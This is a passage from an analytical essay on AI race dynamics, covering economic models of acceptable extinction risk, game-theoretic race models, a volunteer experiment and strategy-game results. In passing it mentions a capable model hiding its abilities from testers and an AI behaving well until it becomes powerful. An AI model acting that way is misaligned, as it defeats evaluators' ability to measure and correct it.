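Most people who die in a given year are old, so the third row uses an assumed average of 15 remaining years for them, compared with 40 for the average living person. Radical life extension removes that difference, because a 90-year-old whom AI could rejuvenate loses as much by dying as a child does. It multiplies the loss from each death during a delay by about 93, from 15 years to 1,400, but the loss per person in an extinction by only 35, from 40 years to 1,400, so waiting becomes harder to justify.

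The last row uses Nick Bostrom's estimate, quoted by Häggström, of how many people might yet live on Earth. If future people count as much as those alive today, a one-year delay is justified if it cuts the risk of extinction by six in a billion. A developer who gives future generations close to full weight can't use the harm of delay as an argument against waiting, unless AI would also protect humanity from other causes of extinction. In that case, a year's delay would have to reduce the risk from AI by more than those other causes add in a year. Häggström thinks arguments about the distant future are unnecessary because everyone alive is also at risk.

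### Growth against survival

Longer lives are only part of what developers promise. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for getting richer. In his simplest model, each year of using AI raises consumption by about 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society should carry on until

*v* = *g* / *δ*

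where *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the yearly risk, and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Here *g*/*δ* is 10. For an average American *v* is about 6, since Jones values a year of life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000. As people grow richer, staying alive matters more to them compared with buying more things, so *v* rises. When it reaches 10, they should stop.

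How long society should run AI depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing (γ = 1), society should run AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If wellbeing levels off faster (γ = 2), society should stop after four and a half years, having become 57% richer and accepted a 4% risk of extinction.

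If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/*δ* falls to 5, which is below 6, so society shouldn't use AI at all, whatever the value of γ. Jones admits that both yearly risks are "completely made up". A developer who doesn't know whether the risk is 1% or 2% can't use this model to defend going ahead.

In a second model the whole risk comes at once, when society adopts AI. Jones works out the highest risk worth taking, first if AI only raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, and then if it also halves the death rate:

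| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In the model, even infinite consumption would justify only a 7% risk when γ is 2, because consumption can raise wellbeing only up to a limit. The benefit of longer lives has no such limit. Longer lives also offset the danger directly, since AI would remove some risks of death while adding another. Giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth, but raises it above 90% if AI also halves the death rate, because every later generation would live longer too.

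By Jones's reasoning, greed is a poor justification for risking extinction. The richer people are, the less they gain from higher consumption, so a founder with billions should be among the most cautious. A billionaire founder who still accepts a 10% risk must be hoping for longer lives, thinking of other people's poverty, or seeking something other than wealth, such as power or fame.

Jones imagines a single planner who decides for everyone. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026), a draft bachelor's thesis, adds a competitor to the same model. With Jones's 1% yearly risk and γ = 1, the planner stops when humanity's chance of survival is 67%. With a close rival, that chance falls to about 25%, because the leader has to take extra risk to stay ahead. Currie also summarises a later paper in which Jones finds that spending about 2% of national income to reduce the risk would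 be reasonable if the risk is around 1%.

### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* persuaded many people that AI might kill everyone. Yet in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that even a high risk is often worth taking. He compares humanity to a patient who must choose between a dangerous operation and certain death from severe heart disease.

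He counts only people who are already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, if it goes well, would keep everybody's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years of life. Launching it with a chance *x* of immediate death for all then lengthens the average life if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If successful AI gave people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33%.

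The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching. Few developers face that choice, so Bostrom's models of waiting are more useful. In the simplest model, the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year while people continue to die. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculates a best wait of about eight months if the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. At the same rate of progress, the best wait is 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50%, and it is best to launch at once if the risk starts at 5%.

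These short waits depend heavily on the assumed death rate. To match a life expectancy of 40 years, Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die every year. The real figure is 0.76%, because most people are fairly young and will not die for decades. With 0.76% in his formula and everything else unchanged, the eight-month wait becomes about eleven years. At a starting risk of 10%, close to what several developers say, the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting nearly five years. The exact waits would be somewhat shorter, because today's population will die faster as it ages, but still far longer than his.

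In one of his other models, Bostrom supposes that researchers learn fastest once they have the finished system to study, so he would move quickly towards AGI and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, and that he leaves the question of future generations to later work.

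Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarised the paper in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), so at least one lab leader knows its argument. The summary doesn't show that anyone at Anthropic acts on that argument.

### Staking other people's lives

Häggström objects that the leading AI developers haven't asked for consent from the people they may be endangering. He imagines a taxi driver who reaches an opening drawbridge and offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse, but the driver at least gave them the choice. Häggström writes that Altman has asked very few or perhaps none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

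Developers could reply that nobody agreed to wait, either, and that sick people who might gladly take the chance will die during a delay. Bostrom's analysis partly supports this. People who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch, while those who are young and comfortable should prefer a later one, so a developer can't assume that everyone would accept the risk. The lab leaders are wealthy and most are far from old, so on Bostrom's account they should want to wait.

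They could also reply that no large project could get everyone's permission. Häggström accepts this, because technological progress would stop if each person had a veto. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. This standard is demanding, and American elections alone couldn't meet it, because most of the people at risk can't vote in them.

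OpenAI seems to agree in part. In its November statement, the company describes how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence as a question "that society must answer". But it also says that continuing to build smarter AI is imperative, so it has already decided part of that question itself.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each release separately, as a developer might do by arguing that the risk from any single model is too small to need permission. If each release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Häggström also thinks developers should have to prove that the risk is small. He thinks their present tests can't do this, partly because a capable model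 might hide its abilities from the testers.

I think the objection that people never consented to the risk is strongest against a company that claims to be shaping the outcome, because a company that can't change the outcome isn't risking anyone's life.

### Do short timelines make people bolder?

In the calculation of losses from delay, a one-year delay means about 62 million lives lost, whether AI is two years away or twenty. But the arrival date does affect how much an extra year improves safety, because it gives researchers 50% more time if AI is two years away and only 5% more if it is twenty years away.

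Bostrom's results are consistent with this. In one of his scenarios, the recommended pause is 1.3 years if AGI is available today with a 20% risk, but under four months if AGI is twenty years away and safety improves by 5% a year in the meantime. Self-interest should also make people more patient when they expect AI soon. A healthy 45-year-old who expects AI in 2028 will almost certainly still be alive if it arrives in 2029, but one who expects it in 2070 may not live that long and has more reason to speed it up.

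Expecting transformative AI soon can still make people more willing to take risks if it convinces them that nobody can stop the technology. Coxon and Hubinger both worked at Anthropic and agreed about the danger and roughly how soon it might come. Coxon resigned and Hubinger stayed, so their shared belief alone didn't determine what either man would risk. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic is trying its best suggests he thinks the company, or his work there, does some good.

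Investors' willingness to lose money is separate from their willingness to risk a catastrophe. An investor who puts $1 billion into a lab can lose at most that amount, and chose to risk it. If the lab causes a catastrophe, the harm falls on 8.2 billion people, including the investor. A purely selfish investor would weigh the profit against his own chance of dying and ignore everyone else's.

Companies can trade financial risk for catastrophic risk, or the reverse. When Anthropic delayed its next model and OpenAI paused training in September, both gave up some commercial advantage to reduce the danger. A developer with heavy debts is less able to do that, and may take more risks with other people's lives because it can't afford to lose more money.

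## What does theory say a developer near the end of a race will do?

A company can fear a catastrophe, know that hurrying makes one more likely, and still hurry because a rival is close behind. Game theorists have tried to work out how much safety such a company would give up. Their models leave out nearly everything about real companies, but they show how the risk changes when only one factor does, such as the size of a lead or the distance to the finish.

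### Racing to the precipice

Several later models build on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In it, teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' safety levels don't affect these probabilities, because the losers never launch an AI.

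A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's *enmity*, or how much it minds the rival winning. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Brockman and Sutskever's fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis suggests a fairly high *e*.

Capability and safety are on the same scale, so a lead can represent time. If complete safety would delay a team by ten months, a two-month lead is a lead of 0.2.

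Suppose there are two teams and each knows how capable the other is. The leader is ahead by *d* and chooses safety *s*.

1. To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − *d*, which is also what overtaking is worth to it.
2. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, which is worth (1 − *e*) × *s* to the follower.
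3. The follower therefore stays behind if (1 − *e*) × *s* ≥ *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.
4. The leader wants to win as safely as it can, so it chooses *s* = *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Safety the follower would have to go below to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.3 |
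| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 |

In the middle row, overtaking and staying behind are both worth 0.3 to the follower, so it has no reason to race. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8 instead, the follower could win with a safety level of almost 0.6. Winning would then be worth almost 0.6 to the follower, compared with 0.48 for staying behind. In the top row, a leader that chose a safety level of 0.3 would lose to a follower willing to accept a 90% chance of disaster, because that follower gets nothing from a rival's success.

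The follower never wins in this model, but its threat to cut corners determines how safe the leader can be. The leader's safety level depends on the follower's enmity, so a leader that bears its rival no ill will still has to cut safety if the rival distrusts it. In this model, letting the follower win wouldn't help, because the follower's AI would be less safe than the leader's. The founders of several labs gave a similar justification for building AI.

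If making AI completely safe took 18 months and the leading American lab were three months ahead (roughly the gap Amodei describes), *d* would be about 0.17, and the leader could be completely safe only if the follower's enmity were 0.17 or less. Nobody knows how long complete safety would take, or whether time alone would be enough, so these numbers only illustrate that a lead of a few months is small if making AI safe takes years.

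### More rivals, and more knowledge of them

To calculate average risks, Armstrong and colleagues give each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. If *μ* is large, teams differ mainly in skill and gain little by cutting safety. If it is small, a mediocre team can jump ahead by taking risks. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
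|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its own capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When every team's capability is known, this is because the average gap between the best two teams shrinks, from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. When no team's capability is known, each of five teams has only a one-in-five chance of winning. Cutting safety improves a team's chances as much as it would with fewer teams, but the added danger matters only if that team wins. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed.

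Adding teams can instead lower the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With *μ* = 6 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks in that situation and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

Better information about rivals usually increases the risk in this race, whereas models of ordinary arms races, where countries accumulate weapons of a known kind, tend to find that it reduces the risk. A team that doesn't know whether it is ahead can't tell whether cutting safety would change the outcome, so it has less reason to try. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so a risk-taker wins only when every team is weak. When all capabilities are public, the winner takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, which happens more often than every team being weak.

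Public information is sometimes safer than private information. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 56% if teams know only their own capability and 42% if they know everyone's. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can undermine the trust that agreements need. Today's developers are probably closest to the bottom row of the table, since public benchmarks rank their released models, though each lab can conceal what it hasn't released.

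### How much luck is involved

These results assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their version, a team whose score is ahead by *g* wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *g*))

where *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. A team ahead by 0.2 wins 77% of the time at *m* = 6 and 99.8% of the time at *m* = 30. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's safety becomes *d*/*e* again.

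Luck affects whether public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. In the high-enmity example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is more dangerous only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, luck matters more and public knowledge is safer. Two evenly matched teams have little reason to cut corners if a small advantage barely changes who wins, and a team that learns it is far ahead or far behind has less reason to do so.

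The model doesn't track time, but being near the end of a race can still matter through decisiveness, because progress tends to become more predictable as a project approaches its goal. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government went on to spend heavily on building a bomb. The Second World War would also explain much of the secrecy and haste, so the example illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence for it.

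If decisiveness does rise near the end, a race can become more dangerous without anyone becoming greedier or more hostile, and publishing capabilities could go from helpful to harmful. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes a related effect in its model of two states deciding whether to race or accept a moratorium. Knowing what superintelligence requires might encourage a confident front-runner to race, but neither side is sure of victory when the requirements are uncertain.

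### A prize 100 steps away

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the distance to the finish as the number of steps, *W*, that a developer needs to reach a prize, *B*. At each step, two developers also share ordinary revenue of 4, with more going to the faster one. A safe developer pays 1 per step for safety. An unsafe one doesn't pay this and moves 1.5 times as fast, so it finishes a 100-step race in the time a safe developer takes to complete 67 steps. But a disaster may wipe out its earnings, and at each step customers may discover that it is unsafe, and then it loses that step's revenue.

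The prize is 10,000. With 100 steps to go, that is 100 per step, or 25 times the ordinary revenue of 4 per step. With a million steps to go, it is 0.01 per step, which is negligible. The prize per step equals the ordinary revenue when 2,500 steps remain.

The table gives a developer's average earnings per step when an unsafe developer has a 60% chance of disaster and a 50% chance of discovery at each step:

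| | 100 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Both are safe | 51 | 1.0 |
| Safe, with an unsafe rival | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe, with a safe rival | 60 | 0.5 |
| Both are unsafe | 31 | 0.6 |

In the short race, a developer earns more by being unsafe whatever its rival does: 60 instead of 51 against a safe rival, and 31 instead of 1.8 against an unsafe one. So both end up unsafe and earn 31 each, although each would have earned 51 if both had been safe. In the long race, where the danger is the same and the only difference is that the prize is further away, a developer earns more by being safe whatever its rival does.

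Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whoever is doing better. Some begin safely and then do whatever their rival did last. This conditional strategy can sustain safety in a long race, because a developer that acts unsafely early on faces many steps of retaliation. It doesn't help in a short race, because an unsafe developer that gains one step on a conditional rival still wins the whole prize.

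For the short race, the prize is so large that the ordinary revenue hardly matters, and two thresholds follow from the speed advantage of 1.5. Two unsafe developers finish 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones but keep their winnings only if they avoid disaster. If *p* is the chance of disaster, both are better off being safe when

(1 − *p*) × 1.5 < 1, or *p* > 0.33

Copying the most successful developers leads to safety only at a much higher risk. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize from a safe rival and half of it from an unsafe one. A safe developer wins half from a safe rival and nothing from an unsafe one. Being unsafe therefore brings three times as much if the two kinds of rival are equally common, so safety spreads only when

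(1 − *p*) × 3 × 1.5 < 1, or *p* > 0.78

Han and colleagues draw different conclusions for three ranges of risk. When the risk is above 78%, developers choose safety without being told to. Between 33% and 78%, they choose to be unsafe even though they would be better off safe, so regulation is needed. Below 33%, regulation would do harm, because everyone gains from the extra speed. With five developers instead of two, the range that needs regulation extends to 94%, because a single unsafe developer can win the prize from all the others. In a long race, developers can be too cautious, and Han and colleagues then recommend encouraging some risk-taking.

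The 33% threshold is useless as a guide to risks of human extinction, because the model leaves out losses to anyone outside the race. That may be reasonable for a failed product. In the basic version, a disaster wipes out only the unsafe developer's earnings. An extended version spreads the loss to its competitors, and the thresholds for the short race stay the same. Many developers put the chance of catastrophe between 10% and 25%, which would be in the range where the model favors leaving them alone, but the threshold can't justify doing so if the catastrophe is extinction.

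The finding about nearness depends less on that assumption, because in a short race the prize outweighs everything else, no matter who bears the losses. The finding also applies whenever developers believe the prize is near, even if they are wrong. A developer who believes there are 100 steps left will make the short-race calculation even if there are a million. Han and colleagues suggest that rhetoric about how close AGI is could strongly influence the race.

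### Seeing a rival stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote both men and work out when two firms could stop without a binding agreement.

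Each of the two firms in the model keeps improving its technology until it decides to stop for good. The danger comes from pushing the most advanced technology further, so it ends when both firms have stopped, and they keep earning from what they have built. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. If its rival has stopped, a firm gains by continuing as long as the percentage growth in its profits exceeds the chance of disaster over the same period. For example, if another month would add 3% to profits and carry a 2% chance of disaster, the firm should continue. If the monthly risk were above 3%, it would prefer to stop, provided its rival stopped too.

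If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race never goes beyond that point, even without a signed agreement. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then want to stop too.

The result changes if a firm is slow to notice that its rival has stopped. The firm that stops first loses ground until its rival finds out, and the danger continues in the meantime. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain. The same happens when trust is low and each firm thinks its rival may be a reckless type that never stops. When trust is high, two rational firms almost always stop. At intermediate levels of trust, both outcomes are possible, and somewhat faster detection can make matters worse, because each firm is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop.

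Fudenberg and Koh point out that the Armstrong model is static, so teams choose once and can't respond to what a rival does. The two models also concern different kinds of information. Knowing how capable a rival is can make a race more dangerous, while learning quickly that a rival has stopped usually makes the race safer. So an inspector who reported only whether a lab had halted training might do more good than one who also published the lab's latest capability scores.

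If a lab stopped training today, rivals would probably notice late, because it might still have finished models to release for months. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes a similar delay in its race model, where new capabilities don't become visible immediately. A real lab can also resume training whenever it likes, so a pause is less reassuring than a permanent stop.

### If there is more than one prize

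Enmity is high partly because the models have only one prize. If coming second is worth 80% as much as coming first, enmity (*e*) is 0.2, and a leader ahead by 0.2 can be completely safe.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines a way to shrink the difference between winning and losing. Every developer promises to give part of any enormous profit from transformative AI to good causes. The losers value some of what those causes do, so losing becomes less painful. In the paper's version of the Armstrong model, if developers mind the donations 40% as much as they mind a disaster, pledging half the profits raises a leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.32 when *d* = 0.2 and *e* = 1. They would have to pledge about 87% for the leader to choose complete safety. However, a company that had just built transformative AI might be powerful enough to break its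 promise.

A larger prize has the opposite effect. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a critical market size, firms race to reach AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value and they would be better off if nobody did.

Greater wealth can reduce the pressure even when there is only one winner, because people gain less from extra consumption when they are already rich. In the race that Currie adds to Jones's model, if the loser forgoes 30% of the winner's consumption, a lead equal to about 3.6 years of AI use is enough for the leader to take no more risk than a single planner would, but half that lead is not.

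### If safety doesn't always slow a team down

In the Armstrong model, every precaution slows a developer down. If precautions slowed developers half as much, the leader could be twice as safe, up to complete safety, without losing its lead. If they didn't slow developers at all, nobody would have a reason to skimp on them. A commenter on *ai arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, suggested that teams may need some safety for their AI to work in the real world. This seems right for a coding assistant that deletes its users' files. It is less convincing for an AI that behaves well until it becomes powerful, because its developer would have no commercial problem to fix until it was too late.

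Customers might also abandon unsafe products. In the model by Han and colleagues, this deters developers from cutting corners when the prize is far away. In the million-step race with a 20% chance of disaster and a safe rival, a safe developer earns 1.0 per step. An unsafe developer earns 1.9 per step if nobody ever finds out, but slightly less than 1.0 if customers find out half the time.

The same threat has almost no effect near the finish. In the 100-step race with a 60% chance of disaster, an unsafe developer facing a safe rival would still earn 60 per step, against 51 for being safe, even if it lost its customers at every step, because it would give up only ordinary revenue and not the prize it is racing for. To change its behaviour, discovery would have to endanger the prize. If an unsafe winner also had about a 45% chance of losing the prize, for instance because a government refused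 to let it deploy the AI, safe behaviour would spread in that race without further regulation.

Whether developers race also depends on who bears the harm from a disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe harms every player equally. That shared harm doesn't affect any player's decision whether to race, however severe it is. Well-designed liability that falls on the company responsible can deter racing. The Armstrong model is less bleak because a follower can reduce the chance of disaster by staying behind, and takes this into account.

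### If the teams believe different things

Armstrong's model assumes the teams agree on how dangerous each safety level is, but an optimistic follower might think the chance of disaster is half what it really is. With *d* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.4, a well-informed follower stays behind when the leader's safety is 0.5. The optimist thinks overtaking would give it a 65% chance of winning safely, and it values staying behind only as much as a 45% chance of doing so. It therefore overtakes, and the leader has to cut safety further to get back in front. This continues until the follower has no safety left to cut, which leaves the leader's safety at 0.2. The optimist never wins, but the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

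Mistakes about a rival's strength can do similar damage. A leader that is 0.2 ahead but believes the lead is 0.1 will choose half as much safety as it needs to. In the laboratory race described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants also took more risks when they were behind. Persuading a developer that it is losing may therefore be enough to make it less careful.

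Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a case from the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build long-range missiles. In 1961, when it had 40, it learned that the Soviet Union had only four. But by 1965 it had built more than 1,000, so fear of being behind can't explain the whole build-up.

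## What do people do when they are put in such a race?

The teams in these models choose whatever they calculate serves them best. Real people may misjudge the odds, copy one another or hate losing. Researchers can't make real AI labs race under different conditions and compare the results, so the evidence comes from volunteers playing for small sums, from strategy games, and from scientists in another field who race to publish.

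### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had volunteers play a shorter version of the 100-step model, which Han co-authored. They recruited the volunteers through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and asked them to act as companies in a technological race.

The software paired strangers. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then saw what the other had done. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, a virtual dice roll after each round had a 20% chance of ending the race, so the average race lasted between nine and ten rounds. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

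Choosing Unsafe also earned more points within the round. Two players who both chose Safe earned 1 point each, and two who both chose Unsafe earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

Choosing Unsafe risked a setback, which wiped out everything a player had earned in the race. Only players who won or tied could suffer one. The risk was a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. With a 60% maximum, a player who chose Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

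The table gives average earnings, in points, for players who make the same choice in every round:

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe, with a safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe, with an unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both are unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, a player earns more by always choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a pair does best if both always choose Safe, but a player whose rival always chooses Unsafe earns more by doing the same. Players could also mix their choices. In a ten-round race against somebody who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe move wins by half a step and carries only a 9% risk, even when the maximum is 90%.

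### Two predictions that failed

People chose Unsafe about 56% of the time both in the group with a maximum risk of 60% and in the group with a maximum of 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han, who preregistered their main hypotheses before collecting any data, had expected people to choose it less often in the 90% group. With a 90% maximum, two players who are always safe earn almost nine times as much as two who are always unsafe. Many participants in that group therefore gave up much of what they could have won.

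The two researchers also expected people's general taste for risk to affect how they raced. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70. People who picked riskier gambles chose Unsafe slightly less often in the race, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

Fernández Domingos and Han then added the group with a 10% maximum, whose members chose Unsafe 64% of the time, more often than the 60% group. (One caption in the paper reverses the comparison, but the summary statistics support the direction given here.) The difference suggests that people respond to danger when the contrast is large enough. But it is not statistically significant in regressions that account for the pairing and for age, sex and nationality. The groups also raced on different dates and differed in nationality, with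 South Africans making up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group.

### Copying a rival

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han searched the data for other patterns. Exploratory findings like these are less reliable than preregistered ones, because anyone who looks for enough patterns will find some that arose by chance. The regressions cover 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onwards.

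The clearest pattern is that participants copied each other, choosing Unsafe more often if the rival had just done so. In the fullest regression, the coefficient for the rival's Unsafe choice is 0.607 for a player who had just chosen Safe and was roughly level with the rival. This multiplies the player's odds of choosing Unsafe by e^0.607, or about 1.8, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

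The size of this effect depends on the statistical method. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a type of regression that allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the race. In that regression, the coefficient drops to 0.282, which multiplies the odds by only 1.3, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.057). The larger estimate may partly reflect pairs in which both people would have chosen Unsafe anyway, which can look like copying. The researchers treat the figures as associations and don't claim that one move caused the next.

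People who opened with Unsafe also had about 1.2 to 1.3 times the odds of choosing it again later, although the lower estimate is only borderline significant. The opening move may reflect a person's temperament, or it may influence how the pair plays afterward.

The paper's title emphasises falling behind, but the evidence that it affects play is weaker than the evidence for copying. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (*p* = 0.048). That result is not significant if the regression leaves out the player's first move. It also seems to disappear for players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, since their summed coefficients suggest that being ahead went with slightly more unsafe play.

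It is hard to separate the effect of players' position from the effect of their character, partly because a player can get one step ahead only by choosing Unsafe two more times than the rival. The players in front are therefore often the ones who like choosing Unsafe. Even the fullest regression leaves most of the variation from round to round unexplained.

Earlier experiments on contests support the idea about falling behind somewhat better. Fernández Domingos and Han summarise them as showing that people often take more risks when they are unlikely to win and when the winner takes more of the prize. The results also vary with the rules of the contest, gender, and whether someone has won or lost before.

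### Small stakes and no bystanders

The participants weren't AI developers. They spent about twenty minutes on the study for £2 and a bonus of at most £5. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished, and most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much having a rival increased Unsafe choices. Some participants may have chosen Unsafe only because it paid more each round.

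The experiment differs most from AI development in who gets hurt. The setback harmed only the winner. The loser kept their earnings, and nobody outside the race lost anything. The experiment can't show whether a person who gambles with £2 of their own would be more careful with strangers' lives, or less careful because strangers would bear most of the harm.

Players also have a reason to hold back because the loser faces no risk of a setback. If the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always chooses Unsafe, a player who chooses Safe once and Unsafe from then on finishes half a step behind and loses the prize, but keeps about 17 points. A player who chooses Unsafe from the start ties, but earns only 7 points on average because of the risk. This incentive wouldn't apply to a company that expected a rival's AI to cause a worldwide catastrophe, because coming second wouldn't protect it.

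Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated players who either never changed their choice or copied the rival's last move. When the simulated players strongly favoured whatever earned most, unsafe play fell almost to zero at high maximum risks, but it stayed much higher among real participants. The simulation matched real behaviour only when its players responded weakly to earnings and often tried strategies at random.

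### Playing the race as a game

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the race to build transformative AI. Typically, two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, such as offering visas to AI researchers or blockading Taiwan, and divides its AI research among the projects on a chart of future technologies. It can keep these choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. A team that builds the most advanced AI rolls dice to find out whether the AI is safe.

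*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling nearly 200 hours. Most games had eight to twelve players. At least 39 included people who worked, or were training to work, in AI development or governance. AI companies arranged four of the games for their own staff.

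When teams did their research in public, the companies almost always began to race. They spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, but put most of their research into making AI more capable. Near the end of a game, they hurriedly added the safety research they had missed or tried to get governments to pay for it. No team ever delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered the chance to wait in almost every game.

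Agreements to slow down or build the AI jointly were rare. When teams reached one, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply or cheat, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader's project before the project was finished, which is the danger Katzke and Futerman describe in *The Manhattan Trap*. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events.

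In almost every game, at least one team championed safety, though the facilitators suspect that some did so to gain influence. Teams sometimes paused development before anyone had reached AGI, and those games often ended better.

### Why the games are weaker evidence

The three people who ran these games also designed them and co-wrote the paper. They had written records of only 17 of the 43 games and relied on memory for much of the rest. A fourth author, who hadn't run any games, asked each of them to list their observations separately before they compared notes. This helps, but they had been swapping lessons for years, so their lists weren't independent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues make most of their claims with words like "often" and "quite a few" instead of counts, so nobody can calculate how much more likely a team was to cut corners when a rival was close.

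The facilitators' rulings also shaped the results. They decided what followed from a pause, so the finding that early pauses led to better endings partly reflects how they think the world works. The finding that no team delayed deployment reflects how the players behaved.

Players were also acting a part, so somebody who played a technology company and ignored safety may have been showing how they think such a company would behave. Many of these players came from circles that already worried about AI races, and they may have confirmed their own expectations. Waiting is also less attractive on the last turn of a game than in life, because there is no later turn in which to benefit from it. The facilitator's secret question about cheating may have given some players the idea.

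The games are still useful for finding moves that simpler models leave out. The teams in Armstrong's model can only choose how safe to be, but players in the games could also steal, bribe, lie and attack, and they did all of these things.

### Scientists racing to publish

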